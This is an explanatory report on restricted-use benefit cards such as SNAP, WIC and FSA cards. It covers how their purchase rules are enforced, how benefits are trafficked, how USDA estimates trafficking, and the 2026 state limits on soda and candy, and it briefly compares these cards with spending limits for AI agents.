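# Restricted-use benefit payments and what they show about limiting what AI agents may buy

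## What a restricted-use payment is and where its rule is checked

A restricted-use payment is money that its holder may spend only on certain goods or at certain sellers. Governments use such payments mostly in welfare. When they want the money spent on food, for example, they load it onto a card that shops accept for bread but not for beer. Paper food stamps once served the same purpose. Tax authorities also use restricted payments, for accounts whose tax advantage depends on what the holder buys. A card payment passes through several computers before approval, and a government can put the rule in any of them.

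Four card programmes, three American and one Australian, are documented well enough to compare. The largest is the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which gives low-income American households a monthly sum for groceries on an electronic benefit transfer (EBT) card. It reaches more than 35 million people (Higham, 2026, *Map shows states with SNAP benefit restrictions as more rules come in*). The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) oversees the programme. Its *What Can SNAP Buy?* lists any food for the household as eligible, including snacks and soft drinks, and excludes alcohol, tobacco, vitamins, hot food and everything that isn't food.

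The Special Supplemental Nutrition Program for Women, Infants, and Children (WIC) is smaller and much narrower. It serves pregnant women, new mothers, and children under five in low-income families. Its card holds mostly monthly quantities of listed foods, such as milk and cereal, instead of dollars.

Health spending cards draw on untaxed money that Americans or their employers set aside for medical costs. The usual accounts are the flexible spending account (FSA), the health reimbursement arrangement (HRA) and the health savings account (HSA). Cardholders may spend the money on whatever the tax code counts as a medical expense.

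Australia's Cashless Debit Card, since abolished, held most of the welfare payment of people in a few selected regions. It was a form of income management, the Australian policy of setting aside part of a welfare payment for approved kinds of spending. The card could not be used to buy alcohol, gambling products or cash equivalents such as gift cards, according to LS Retail's *Restricted Items and Merchants in Scope*, part of a manual for shop software. Its rules listed only what people couldn't buy, so they allowed any product that nobody had thought about when writing them, whereas a WIC card would refuse it.

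### From the till to the bank

These payments follow roughly the same path as any debit card payment. The cashier scans the goods, and the till looks up each barcode in the store's own price file and adds up the bill. When the customer presents the card, the store's equipment sends an authorisation request through the store's bank and a card network to the issuer, the bank behind the card. The issuer's computer checks the balance and any rules attached to the card, and approves or refuses the payment within seconds. SNAP payments run over a separate network, where a contractor working for the state takes the issuer's place, but CalFresh Guide's *What is EBT?*, a legal guide to Californian food benefits, calls the arrangement "essentially a debit card system".

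An ordinary authorisation request contains the amount, the time, and the identity and type of the seller, but no list of goods. This causes most of the difficulty with restricted-use payments, because the rule concerns goods and the issuer, which has the power to refuse the payment, knows the total but not what is being bought. For example, each record in USDA's anti-fraud database of SNAP payments holds the household's account number, the card, the store, the date and time, the amount and the balance beforehand, but none of the fields that USDA describes identifies a product. In a separate report, USDA examined four technical options for collecting item-level data, two over existing payment lines and two over new ones.

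A rule can be applied at four points on this path: when someone decides which stores may take the card, when the issuer checks what type of seller it is, when the till checks the goods, and after the sale.

The first check is whether a store may accept the payment at all. SNAP works only at stores that USDA has authorised, and a store qualifies largely by what it stocks. From 11 February 2027, it will need seven varieties in each of four staple categories and three units of each variety, or 84 items in total, according to News India Times' *SNAP Rules Moved Again*. The stocking rule does not determine what customers may buy. When USDA stopped counting butter and jerky towards the minimum, it told retailers that customers could still buy both with SNAP. To accept health cards, a pharmacy or grocery must either run an approved item-checking till or certify that 90% of its receipts in the previous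 year were for eligible expenses, according to ASIFlex's *Inventory Information Approval System (IIAS) (aka Inventory Control System)*, a page for FSA cardholders.

The merchant category code (MCC) is a four-digit code that tells the card network what kind of business a seller is. Bitnob, a card vendor, warns in its manual *Restricted Merchant Categories (MCCs) and Real Merchant Behavior* that an issuer that has blocked a code will refuse the payment even when the account has enough money. New Hampshire DHHS's *SR 15-27* (2015) describes the state's plan to use the codes to stop welfare cash on EBT cards from being used at gaming establishments (7995) and adult entertainment venues (7273 or 7297). This is about the easiest check to add, because the authorisation request already includes the code and the store doesn't have to install anything.

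But the code describes the shop rather than the items bought. Kit's *Merchant blocks*, a help page for an Australian children's card, tells parents that blocking a category stops every purchase in the store, and that some stores carry the wrong code until their bank corrects it. For benefits, the opposite failure, letting through purchases the rules forbid, matters more. It arises at mixed merchants, which sell both permitted and forbidden goods. A supermarket with a wine aisle still has a supermarket's code, so an issuer that relies on codes alone must either block the whole store, milk included, or allow the wine. True Link's *Managing Merchandise Purchases at a Merchant*, a help page for a restricted prepaid card, says the card can't control what someone buys inside a permitted store, including gift cards, and suggests that whoever manages the card ask for itemised receipts.

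To restrict the goods themselves, a programme needs an item-level check, which compares each product in the basket with a list before anyone approves the payment. The check has to start at the till, because the barcodes are there. A SNAP till charges the EBT card for the eligible items and leaves the rest of the bill for other money. In an example from *The SNAP Ban*, a guide by the till vendor NRS Plus, the card pays about $12 of a $15 basket of bread, eggs and soda in a state that restricts soda. A till that handles FSA and HRA cards instead sorts the goods and fills in extra fields in the authorisation request, which the issuer uses to make its decision, according to Visa's *IIAS Requirements for FSAs and HRAs*. A purchase is a split payment when the restricted card pays for the permitted items and other money pays for the rest.

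This works only if every product is labeled correctly, and often the shopkeeper has to do the labeling. When states began restricting soda and candy, USDA left retailers to update their own tills and train their staff. The brand of till that News India Times discusses keeps accepting EBT for a restricted item until the owner edits the price file. The owner can restrict a whole candy department with one change, but has to change each restricted product separately in a drinks department that holds both soda and pure juice. Most states have published no clear list of restricted products.

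Review after the purchase has the best information of the four, because a person can read a receipt, compare months of transactions or go and try to buy something. For health cards, this review relies on substantiation, which is proof that a purchase was a qualifying medical expense. For the new state limits on SNAP, federal investigators try to buy restricted items. After a first failure the store gets a warning letter, and after a second finding following a 30-day period it can be removed from the programme, according to *FNS Releases SNAP Clarifications on Retailer Compliance* from NACS, the convenience stores' trade association. However, the money has already been spent by the time of the review, and investigators can visit only a fraction of stores.

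### One basket, four cards

Suppose a customer brings $25 of shopping to a supermarket till: milk ($4), cola ($3), hearing-aid batteries ($8) and wine ($10). Suppose also that there is no sales tax, and that the store accepts all four cards and runs an item-level check for each, although the cards are not all used in the same place.

| Card | Milk $4 | Cola $3 | Batteries $8 | Wine $10 | Card pays |
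|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAP, most states | yes | yes | no | no | $7 |
| SNAP, twelve states with limits in force | yes | no | no | no | $4 |
| WIC | yes, if listed | no | no | no | $4 |
| Health card (FSA) | no | no | yes | no | $8 |
| Cashless Debit Card | yes | yes | yes | no | $15, after refusing $25 |

SNAP won't pay for the batteries, because they aren't food, or the wine, because it is alcohol. Whether it pays for the cola depends on the state. The federal definition of food includes cola, and in June 2026 a judge held that USDA had disregarded that definition when it approved state limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge rules government can't stop SNAP dollars from buying candy* (2026). The ruling ended five states' limits, but others remain. *SNAP benefits update* (Blake, 2026) counts 19 states with restrictions as of 1 December 2026, though seven of these don't start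 until 2027 or 2028. The twelve already in effect all exclude ordinary sugared cola, according to the descriptions in USDA's *SNAP Food Restriction Waivers*.

WIC pays for the milk if its type and size are on the state's list and the family has milk left in its monthly allowance. The FSA card pays only for the batteries. ASIFlex gives a similar example, in which a shopper buys a six-pack of cola and hearing-aid batteries. The card covers the batteries, and the cashier asks for another form of payment for the cola. An HSA card may well go through for more than the batteries, because the account holder must account for the spending on a tax return.

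Unlike the other cards, the Cashless Debit Card had its item check applied to the basket as a whole. According to LS Retail's *POS Sales*, the till sends the PIN pad a true-or-false flag for whether the basket contains anything restricted. If a $25 basket includes a $10 bottle of wine, the flag is true and the PIN pad rejects the full amount. The cashier can then remove the wine and try again, or put $15 on the card and accept $10 some other way, without rescanning anything. After the card has paid, the till also stops the cashier from cancelling permitted items if that would leave the card paying for restricted ones. Services Australia's *SmartCard product level blocking* describes the same sequence of refusal and then split payment for the SmartCard, another Australian welfare card.

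These results depend on the store having the check, and the cards behave differently without it. A supermarket with neither an approved system nor the 90% certificate has to decline the FSA card, so the customer can't use it for the batteries either. With the Australian software, a store that had not switched on item blocking sent a flag of false whatever was in the basket, so nothing in the payment message would have stopped the card from paying for the wine. For SmartCard stores without item blocking, Services Australia falls back on an agreement under which the store typically accepts the card at only one PIN pad, set aside for unrestricted goods, leaving staff to enforce the rule.

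A customer with $21 of other money can take the whole basket home whichever card they hold. USDA notes that under the soda limits, people may still buy the restricted products with money other than SNAP. This breaks no rule, and it means the restriction most affects people who have little besides the benefit.

### How restricted money escapes

Diversion occurs when restricted money is spent, by any route, on something the rule forbids. There are several routes, and the four checks do not work equally well against all of them.

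Trafficking means exchanging benefits for cash, usually with a store that rings up a false sale. For example, the shopkeeper charges the EBT card $25 for groceries the customer doesn't receive, hands over perhaps $15 in cash and keeps the difference. The sale passes every check made before the purchase, because the store is authorised, the PIN is correct and the till reports eligible food. A later review may catch it, because false sales can leave unusual patterns in amounts and times, and USDA keeps its transaction database for this purpose.

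Holders can get around the restriction without a dishonest shopkeeper by buying permitted items with restricted money and reselling them for cash. For example, a neighbour pays $12 for $15 worth of milk, cola and batteries, and the holder spends the $12 on wine. The store's sale is genuine, and the rule is broken later, outside the payment system. Federal SNAP rules treat some resale as trafficking, but a check that catches dishonest stores will do little about it.

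Items can also be misclassified without anyone intending it. If the owner forgets to update the price file, cola goes through as eligible. The opposite mistake blocks a permitted item, which prevents the purchase but diverts no money; LS Retail's software lets a manager override the flag for that one transaction. Finally, nobody checks the items in some purchases, such as a basket at a mixed merchant where the issuer looks only at the merchant code. Unchecked purchases leave little evidence, so a programme with weak checks can look as though it has no diversion.

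Card theft is different from breaking a purchase rule, although news reports on benefit fraud often treat the two as one problem. A thief who copies an EBT card steals the holder's money. South Carolina DSS (2026) announced that it would block out-of-state and online EBT payments to protect recipients' benefits. Eligibility errors are also a separate problem, because the agency pays the wrong household or the wrong amount before anyone has bought anything. Figures for card theft or eligibility errors don't show whether a purchase rule works.

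An AI agent, an AI system that takes actions for someone, shops under a similar rule because its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) wants it to buy some things and not others. Payment firms have begun to build such limits for agents. Benefit cards have applied rules of this kind to millions of people for years, so they give some idea of how much money is used in ways the rules forbid, who pays for the checking and what cardholders think of the restrictions.

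## Food benefits traded for cash in the United States (SNAP)

For most of SNAP's history, stores only had to separate food from alcohol, household goods and hot meals at checkout, though recent state limits on soda and candy have complicated this. USDA focused its own enforcement on stores, because only an authorised store can redeem SNAP benefits for money.

A shop that wants to take EBT cards applies to the Food and Nutrition Service (FNS), the part of USDA that runs SNAP. According to *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2018), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), FNS checks what the shop stocks, sometimes by visiting, and generally authorises it for five years. The number of authorised stores grew from about 162,000 in 2007 to more than 250,000 in 2017, with much of the growth in convenience stores and small groceries.

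FNS deliberately allowed shops with very little food to accept SNAP benefits. In 2006, when 12 items were enough to qualify, officials told GAO that they wanted people in poor areas without large groceries to have somewhere to shop. The minimum was 36 items by 2018 and will be 84 in 2027. A higher minimum makes it harder for a shop to join mainly to trade benefits for cash, but it may also exclude the only food shop in a neighbourhood.

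### A $100 false sale

Typically, a shopkeeper charges $100 to a customer's EBT card as if for groceries, but hands over $50 in cash and no food. The government later repays the shop the full $100, so the shopkeeper makes $50 without giving up any stock, which an honest sale would require.

GAO also describes an indirect version, in which the shopkeeper pays the customer $50 for the use of the card and then uses it to buy $100 of products at another store, perhaps to resell at a higher price. The second store has sold real, eligible food, so its till and payment records look normal.

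Trafficking doesn't add to what SNAP costs, because the government pays $100 whether the customer gets groceries or cash. The cardholder bears the loss, giving up $100 of food for $50 that can pay the rent or buy wine. In a USDA study, *The Extent of Trafficking in The Food Stamp Program*, Macaluso (2003) reasoned that few people would accept such a price unless they badly needed cash, and found the highest trafficking rates in the poorest neighbourhoods. The official estimates treat the whole $100 as diverted, although some of the $50 may be spent on food.

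### How card records expose a store

USDA receives a record of every SNAP purchase. Its ALERT system (the Anti-fraud Locator using EBT Retailer Transactions) scans the records for suspicious patterns, and its Food and Nutrition Service (FNS) gives each store a numeric score. Stores above a threshold go on a Watch List if they also meet other criteria, such as a minimum level of monthly SNAP sales. FNS keeps the scores and the factors behind the list secret, but as part of the review it compares stores with similar ones. For example, a corner shop with two shelves of canned food might regularly take $100 payments while similar shops nearby take $10. The records don't list products, so analysts can't tell whether the shop sold any food, but they can see that the payments are unusually large for such a shop.

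Staff drop stores whose suspicious transactions have an obvious innocent explanation. For the rest, FNS either sends an undercover investigator, who offers to sell benefits for cash, or sends a charge letter listing the transactions. An owner who can't explain them loses the store's authorisation, even though nobody has seen a false sale. The owner can ask a separate branch of FNS to review the decision, and then go to court.

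In fiscal year 2016, the Food and Nutrition Service (FNS) reviewed the transactions of nearly 9% of stores and sent investigators to just over 1%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Errors and Fraud in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)*. Card records were the main source for over 80% of the trafficking FNS detected. The agency permanently disqualified 1,842 stores for trafficking that year, fewer than 1% of the total.

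A store caught trading benefits for cash is normally disqualified permanently, whatever the amount. A few owners who can prove that they had a working compliance programme pay a fine instead. A store disqualified from SNAP also loses WIC for the same length of time, and a store caught cheating WIC loses SNAP in the same way. The government can also reclaim the money and bar the owners from doing business with it. An owner who sells the store while disqualified owes a further penalty, which averaged about $29,000 in 2016. Some owners try to avoid disqualification through a sham sale to a spouse or relative, who then applies for a new authorisation. Serious cases can lead to up to 20 years in prison.

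When cardholders trade benefits for cash, state agencies can bar them from SNAP for a year or more, sometimes permanently, and the adults in the household generally have to repay the benefits.

GAO found two gaps in the policing of stores. Congress authorised USDA to toughen its penalties in 2008, but USDA had not done so ten years later, and by July 2025 officials expected even the proposed rule to slip to December 2026. FNS also rechecked every store on the same five-year cycle, although its own policy called for annual checks of some risky ones. FNS has since tried earlier checks on 366 high-risk stores. More of these lost their authorisation than did high-risk stores on the normal cycle, but the difference was not statistically significant, and most of the stores that FNS removed were already under investigation. FNS concluded that early rechecks weren't worth the cost. GAO has kept its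 recommendation open because FNS never quantified the costs and benefits. The trial gives some reason to think that more frequent paperwork adds little once payments are monitored.

### The official estimates

USDA has estimated trafficking by stores eight times since the 1990s. The table gives seven of the results.

| Years | Trafficked per year | Share of benefits | Evidence behind the estimate |
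|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | $815 million | 3.8% | undercover visits |
| 1996–1998 | $660 million | 3.5% | undercover visits |
| 1999–2002 | $395 million | 2.5% | undercover visits and card-record cases |
| 2002–2005 | $241 million | 1.0% | the same, plus closed Watch List cases |
| 2006–2008 | $330 million | 1.0% | as for 2002–2005 |
| 2012–2014 | $1.08 billion | 1.5% | as for 2002–2005 |
| 2015–2017, older definition | $1.27 billion | 2.0% | as for 2002–2005 |
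| 2015–2017, updated definition | $1.02 billion | 1.6% | as for 2002–2005, with a stricter test of trafficking |

The remaining study, of 2009–2011, put the share at 1.3%.

The last two rows cover the same years and programme but differ in which stores they count as traffickers. Both come from Wilson (2021), *The Extent of Trafficking in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program*, which a contractor produced for USDA. The older definition counted any store that USDA had permanently disqualified, whatever the reason and even if it was later cleared. The updated definition counts a store only if the recorded reason was trafficking and the disqualification still stood in September 2018. Wilson kept the older figures because only they can be compared with earlier studies.

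*The Extent of Trafficking in SNAP*, the web summary of the study by USDA's Food and Nutrition Service, mixes older and updated estimates. It gives the updated shares of benefits trafficked (1.6%) and stores involved (12.7%) next to the older dollar figure of $1.27 billion. Stores took in about $65.1 billion of SNAP benefits a year in that period, so 1.6% is about $1.0 billion. The $1.27 billion figure goes with the older estimates of 2.0% of benefits and 14.3% of stores.

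Under both definitions, small stores accounted for more than 95% of SNAP trafficking but 15% of SNAP spending. Under the updated definition, about a quarter of small groceries and 17% of convenience stores trafficked benefits. Supermarkets received most SNAP spending, and their estimated trafficking was zero.

### How USDA gets from a few thousand stores to a billion dollars

USDA can't observe trafficking directly, so it starts with the stores it has caught. For 2015–2017, under the older definition, Wilson's sample had 24,484 stores that had been investigated or had gone through a Watch List review or similar case. Of these, 5,536 (22.6%) had trafficked. Investigators choose stores that look suspicious, so this share is too high for stores in general.

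To correct for this, Wilson weighted the sample to match all 311,697 stores in store type, ownership, SNAP sales, and the poverty and urbanisation of the surrounding area. Supermarkets were 13% of all stores but under 4% of the sample, so each sampled supermarket received extra weight. The weighted estimate was 44,554 trafficking stores, about eight times the number that had been caught.

USDA next estimates the dollar value of this trade. Nobody knows what share of a dishonest store's SNAP sales are really trades for cash, so USDA assumes 90% for small stores and 40% for large ones. If an investigator once catches a convenience store that takes $100,000 a year in SNAP payments giving $50 for $100 of benefits, the estimate includes $90,000 from that store. A supermarket that takes $2 million would add $800,000, even if only one clerk was involved.

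A former official told GAO that USDA chose the two percentages, 90% and 40%, after asking its investigators in the 1990s. The investigators disagreed with one another but generally accepted that these figures were too high, and USDA used them because it would rather overstate the problem than understate it. USDA had not tested the percentages since, although it could have used the payment records of stores known to have trafficked to measure how much of their business fitted the pattern. USDA's inspector general already does something similar when it prosecutes a store owner.

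GAO also objected that the numbers looked too exact. USDA had reported about $1 billion a year for 2012–2014, but the appendices of the same study supported estimates from $960 million to $4.7 billion. The ranges in Wilson's tables reflect only the variation from drawing different stores from the same sample. Changing an assumption changes the estimate much more. If 18% of the stores that USDA reviewed and cleared were actually trafficking, the 2015–2017 figure would be $4.3 billion, or 6.6% of benefits.

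The obvious remedy is to investigate a random sample of stores, which USDA estimated would cost between $11.5 million and $38 million because investigators would have to visit thousands of stores not suspected of trafficking. The 2012–2014 study cost about $67,000. Several experts suggested a cheaper option, using the Watch List score in the weighting, but USDA had not evaluated it as of 2018.

Changes in the evidence also make the trend hard to interpret. The largest proportional fall in the table, from 2.5% to 1.0%, came when USDA added closed Watch List cases to the sample. Many of those stores had been cleared, so adding them lowered the share of guilty stores in the sample. When Wilson removed the cleared Watch List stores from the 2015–2017 sample, the estimate rose from 2.0% to 3.1%. It is therefore unclear how much of the early fall was real.

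The later rise, from 1.0% to 2.0%, is more reliable because the method stayed the same. USDA attributes the rise to more convenience stores joining SNAP. That is probably part of the reason, but the share of convenience stores and small groceries that trafficked also went up between the last two studies. Better detection could have contributed too, since the studies count only the stores that USDA catches.

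There is no newer estimate. USDA postponed the next study until 2026, citing data problems from the pandemic, and as of July 2025 its officials could not tell GAO when the study would take place. The 90% and 40% assumptions remained untested.

### What the estimates leave out

The legal definition of trafficking covers much more than USDA's estimates do. It includes cardholders reselling what they bought, and people buying drinks in deposit bottles, pouring them away and returning the empties for the deposit. Both can happen without a dishonest store, but the estimates are based only on dishonest stores.

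The store figure can miss benefits sold between individuals. If a neighbour pays $50 for the use of a card and its PIN, then buys $100 of groceries at an honest supermarket, the cardholder has sold benefits for cash but the store has done nothing wrong. Macaluso argued that the store figure is the most that trafficking could amount to, because benefits sold on the street must end up at an authorised store before anyone can collect money from the government. That argument holds when the last buyer takes the benefits to a crooked shopkeeper, but not in this example. Macaluso accepted that the study had no data on restaurants and unauthorised shops that use other people's benefits to buy stock.

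The estimates also miss some stores that trade benefits for cash. A shopkeeper who deals only with people he knows will turn away an undercover investigator, and card records reveal only some of these stores. Investigators also look for stores that let customers buy prohibited items such as beer with SNAP, but the estimates aren't designed to measure these sales, which don't involve trading benefits for cash.

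The 53 state agencies that pursue cardholders for fraud have no uniform way of tracking it, and the Congressional Research Service notes that there is no standard rate for trafficking by recipients. The 1.6% figure is a deliberately high estimate that covers only false sales by stores, so it can't serve as a total for diversion in SNAP.

### What changed when cards replaced paper

Almost all food stamp benefits were paper coupons in 1993, but only about 20% were by 1999–2002. A coupon worked rather like cash, since the holder could sell it on the street and the buyer could spend it or pass it on. The cards that replaced coupons need a PIN and leave a record of each use, so it became harder to sell benefits outside a store and easier to spot large-scale trafficking.

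Trafficking fell by more than half over the same period, a drop of $422 million. Macaluso estimated that 57% of the drop came from the programme shrinking and 20% from a shift in spending from small stores to supermarkets. The remaining $98 million, or 23%, was due to all other causes, including the cards, but Macaluso had no data to test the cards' effect directly.

Shopkeepers could still fake sales after cards replaced paper coupons, because ringing up $100 of groceries they never sold is as easy as accepting coupons was. At small groceries, about one food stamp dollar in six was trafficked in 1993 and in 1996–1998, and about one in five in 2015–2017.

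Cards changed how USDA catches traffickers. Undercover investigators found trafficking in 21% of their cases in 1994 and 7% in 2002. Trafficking may have declined, shopkeepers may have become warier, or methods that worked with coupons may have worked less well with cards. Cases built on card records offset this drop, so the number of stores caught each year stayed about the same.

Cardholders can also sell the card and ask for a new one, so states watch for people who request four replacements in a year. Thieves steal benefits by copying EBT cards, most of which still have no chip, with devices hidden in payment terminals. USDA replaced about $320 million of stolen benefits between October 2022 and December 2024, according to Route Fifty's *Agriculture focuses on SNAP fraud, while experts worry EBT theft will go unabated*.

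### The fraud claims of 2025

In 2025 the agriculture secretary, Brooke Rollins, called fraud in SNAP "rampant" and demanded that states hand over data on recipients, including names, dates of birth and Social Security numbers. Nearly 30 states complied. More than 20 others sued, and in October a federal judge issued a preliminary injunction against the demand. In December Rollins said the department would withhold federal funding from states that kept refusing. She also said the data showed 186,000 dead people receiving benefits and 500,000 people receiving them in more than one state.

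Both numbers concern eligibility rather than purchases, and they are hard to judge even as measures of eligibility. The data go back to 2020, so they should be compared with everyone enrolled since then, a larger group than the 42 million or so who use SNAP in a given month. USDA hadn't explained how it reached the numbers, so it is unclear how much money was involved, how long payments continued after a death, or how many of the 500,000 had simply moved.

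Two other figures cited in the debate over SNAP fraud do not show how common trafficking is. The payment error rate, 10.93% in fiscal year 2024, is the share of benefits that states paid in the wrong amount or to the wrong household. It includes underpayments, and USDA describes the errors as largely unintentional. People who think fraud is rare cite the fraud claims that states established in fiscal year 2023, which were worth 0.06% of benefits. That figure covers only the cases that a state detected, proved and tried to collect on, so it is a minimum.

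The same confusion affects arguments about whether enforcement works. Overpayments are eligibility errors, so there is no reason to expect policing stores to reduce them. Yet the Mercatus Center at George Mason University contrasts a 350% rise in spending on retailer integrity and trafficking from 2012 to 2023 with a continued surge in overpayments.

Route Fifty quotes a USDA spokesperson as saying that fraud rates had previously only been "assumed". That is partly true of trafficking, because the dollar estimate depends on the 90% and 40% guesses. Records of stores already caught trafficking, which USDA has had all along, would help improve that estimate, but a list of names and Social Security numbers would not.

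## The 2026 limits on buying soda and candy with SNAP

Until 2026, SNAP's purchase rule was fairly easy to apply. Apart from a few broad exclusions, a shopkeeper only had to know whether an item was food, so beans and toffee were both allowed. The violation USDA worried about most was trafficking, which usually requires a dishonest store. Under the new state limits, a store can also break the rules by mistake, for example by entering a chocolate bar wrongly in its price file.

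### From refusal to approval

The House version of the Food Stamp Act of 1964 would have barred sugary drinks, but the final law didn't, according to *The Effects of SNAP Sugary Drink Restrictions on Consumption and Welfare* (Allcott, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2026). In 2003, Minnesota asked USDA for permission to exclude candy and soda. USDA refused, saying that any definition of junk food would be arbitrary and that the limits would stigmatise recipients. It also refused New York City's 2010 request, saying the rule would be too complex and its effect on obesity unclear. Maine asked in 2015 and again in 2017, and was refused first by the Obama administration and then by the Trump administration. Fortune (2025) attributes the refusals to USDA research, which concluded that limits would be costly and might not change what people bought.

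The second Trump administration reversed this policy. In April 2025 it invited states to apply for waivers, and by the end of May it had approved Nebraska, Indiana and Iowa. By July 2026 it had approved 23 states, 20 of which had voted for Trump in 2024. It used a provision of the SNAP law that lets USDA waive ordinary rules for demonstration projects. Each approval lasts two years, after which USDA decides whether to extend it, "with or without evidence to guide that decision", according to the Milbank Memorial Fund.

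The first limits began on 1 January 2026 in five states. Three of those five (Iowa, Nebraska and West Virginia) had to stop in July because of a court ruling. As of 1 December, Blake lists these twelve states with limits in force:

| State | In force from (2026) | What SNAP no longer pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Indiana | 1 January | soft drinks, candy |
| Utah | 1 January | soft drinks |
| Idaho | 15 February | soda, candy |
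| Oklahoma | 15 February | soft drinks, candy |
| Louisiana | 18 February | soft drinks, energy drinks, candy |
| Texas | 1 April | sweetened drinks, candy |
| Florida | 20 April | soda, energy drinks, candy, ready-made desserts |
| Arkansas | 1 July | soda, energy drinks, drinks with less than 50% juice, candy |
| Montana | 1 November | high-sugar drinks, energy drinks, candy, prepared desserts |
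| North Dakota | 1 November | sweetened drinks, energy drinks, candy |
| South Carolina | 1 November | soft drinks, energy drinks, other sweetened drinks, candy |
| Virginia | 1 November | sweetened drinks |

Nebraska is due to start again on 1 January 2027 under a new approval. Wyoming, Kansas, Missouri, Hawaii and Ohio follow between February and April 2027, and Nevada in February 2028.

### One product, different rules

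Each state wrote its own definitions, so the rules differ more than the table suggests. *Short-Run Impacts of SNAP Restriction Waivers on Beverage Purchases* (Frisvold and Lozano-Rojas, 2026) quotes the wording for the first ten states.

Idaho's definition of candy covers sweetened bars, drops and pieces but excludes anything that contains flour. SNAP therefore pays for a KitKat in Idaho, because its wafer contains flour, while a granola bar made without flour may count as candy. Louisiana's definition includes bars made with flour and exempts granola bars and protein bars by name, so SNAP there pays for the granola bar but not the KitKat.

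States also define restricted drinks differently. Oklahoma counts sports drinks as soft drinks, whereas Florida tells retailers that they aren't restricted, so SNAP pays for Gatorade in Florida but not in Oklahoma. A drink that is 60% juice is allowed in Idaho, which sets the threshold at 50%, but not in Oklahoma, which requires 100%. Some of the definitions are also hard to follow. Louisiana defines soft drinks as carbonated drinks containing high-fructose corn syrup or artificial sweeteners, which on a literal reading leaves out a cola made with cane sugar. Florida's definition of soda includes artificially sweetened drinks but exempts any drink with less than five grams of added sugar, which would seem to allow diet cola. Frisvold and Lozano-Rojas nevertheless count Florida among the states that restrict diet soda.

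Most of these definitions depend on the recipe, so someone can usually tell from the packet whether a food is excluded. Florida's prepared desserts are an exception, because that category depends partly on whether a food consists mostly of "chemically" modified substances. Oklahoma defines candy as whatever a company markets or sells as candy, including own-brand items that the store itself classes as candy. Before the court ruling, Iowa excluded the foods on which it charged sales tax, which was practical because stores already had to identify taxable items at the till.

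WIC's card works from a list of approved products, but most states with SNAP limits give stores no comprehensive list of restricted products, so retailers there have to apply the state's definition to everything they sell. More than 650,000 food and drink products are on the American market, and manufacturers add thousands each year, according to the trade publication Abasto. Most chains that operate in several states don't set up their tills state by state. The problem will be especially visible in Kansas City, which spans the border between Kansas and Missouri. Both states start their limits on 15 February 2027, but Kansas restricts drinks with natural or artificial sweeteners, while Missouri uses a threshold of 10 grams of sugar. As described, these rules would stop SNAP from paying for diet cola on the Kansas side of the city but not on the Missouri side.

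Fountain drinks are even harder to restrict because the till usually records only the size of the cup, not whether it holds cola or water. Some stores now check what customers pour, and others have stopped accepting SNAP for any fountain drinks.

A store that accepts SNAP benefits for restricted items twice can lose its SNAP authorisation. USDA gives retailers 90 days from the start of a state's limits before it sends anyone to try to buy restricted items. For the four states that began on 1 November, that period ends around 30 January 2027. Convenience-store groups complain that 90 days is too short for updating tills, and that the policy treats an honest mistake like a deliberate violation. The comparison with trafficking gives their second point some support, because a store loses its authorisation for trafficking when it takes part in fraud, but could lose it here over two mislabelled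 products.

### What the limits cost stores

Retailers pay for the tills, product research and training that the limits require. A 2025 study by Timothy J. Richards, released by associations of SNAP retailers, put the cost at $1.6 billion to set up the limits and $759.1 million a year afterwards. Three groups representing convenience stores, truck stops and fuel sellers cited the study in an October 2026 letter urging USDA to halt the limits until Congress authorises them. The study dates from before any state had started, so its figures are forecasts, and the retailers' groups have an interest in a high number.

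*How You Can Help Protect SNAP Choice*, by FRAC, an anti-hunger group that also opposes the limits, breaks the initial cost down into about $1.0 billion for convenience stores, $305 million for supermarkets, $216 million for supercentres and $12 million for small groceries. Convenience stores make up most of the total because there are so many of them. The study assumes that every store of a given type pays the same amount, even if one gets a free update from its till supplier and another has to buy new equipment.

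Abasto does not say which states the $1.0 billion total covers, and the cost per store depends heavily on this. The three trade groups say that more than 117,000 of their stores accept SNAP nationwide. The total comes to about $8,500 a store if it covers the whole country, or closer to $22,000 if it covers only the 23 states that had won approval, assuming that convenience stores are as common there as elsewhere. The lower figure looks more like the price of updating a till and training staff, which suggests the estimate is national, but that is a guess. A national cost of $759 million a year would equal about 0.8% of the $95.8 billion that SNAP paid out in fiscal year 2025.

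Small shops have the least to gain from paying to comply with the limits. About 40,000 supermarkets, superstores and online sellers took 84% of SNAP benefits in fiscal year 2024, according to FRAC's *SNAP Choice Restriction Waivers Risks*. The other 220,000 or so stores shared almost all the rest, which works out at roughly $65,000 each for the year. A small shop might reasonably decide to stop taking EBT cards, and in some neighbourhoods a small shop is the only place to buy food within walking distance.

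So far there is little sign that the limits have driven stores out of SNAP. Frisvold and Lozano-Rojas counted authorised retailers in June 2025 and again in June 2026. In the ten states that started early, the number fell from 59,860 to 55,213, or 7.8%. It also fell by 6.8% in states with approved limits that had not yet begun, and by 8.5% in states with no limits. A regression on counts going back to 2022 showed no statistically significant effect.

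This evidence combines every type of store, so larger changes among other stores could hide a rise in the number of small shops leaving. It also ends in June, too early to show much effect from penalties. USDA could not begin test purchases in the first five states until April, and a store loses its authorisation only after a second violation, so few shops can have left because of a penalty by then.

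### Why economists expected no effect

The limits are meant to reduce soda drinking, but standard economic theory predicts that they won't for most households, because these households already spend some of their own money on groceries and can use it to buy soda. Allcott and colleagues report that the average monthly SNAP benefit was $353 in 2024 and that the average household on SNAP spent about $505 a month on groceries in 2023, so about $150 came from its own pocket.

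Suppose such a household buys $20 of soda a month with its EBT card, and the state then stops allowing soda purchases with the card. The household can buy the soda with its own money and use the card for $20 of bread and milk that it used to buy with cash. It ends the month with the same groceries and the same amount of cash.

Economists call a household inframarginal if it would spend more than its benefit on permitted food anyway. For such a household, restricted money is as good as cash. Only a household with little or no grocery money beyond the benefit has to give something up. Earlier studies estimated that 84% and 94% of SNAP households were inframarginal. The economist Diane Schanzenbach predicted in 2017 that a soda ban would change how people paid but probably not how much soda they bought. Before releasing their results, Allcott and colleagues asked 336 researchers in economics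 and public health for predictions, and about half expected purchases to fall by 5% or less.

### Soda purchases fell anyway

Frisvold and Lozano-Rojas tested the prediction on the purchases of 5,073 SNAP households from July 2025 to June 2026. The households belong to a panel run by the market research firm NielsenIQ and report purchases by scanning receipts with a phone app or linking their email and store accounts. Of the households, 1,151 lived in the ten states that began limits between January and April 2026. The other 3,922 served as the comparison group.

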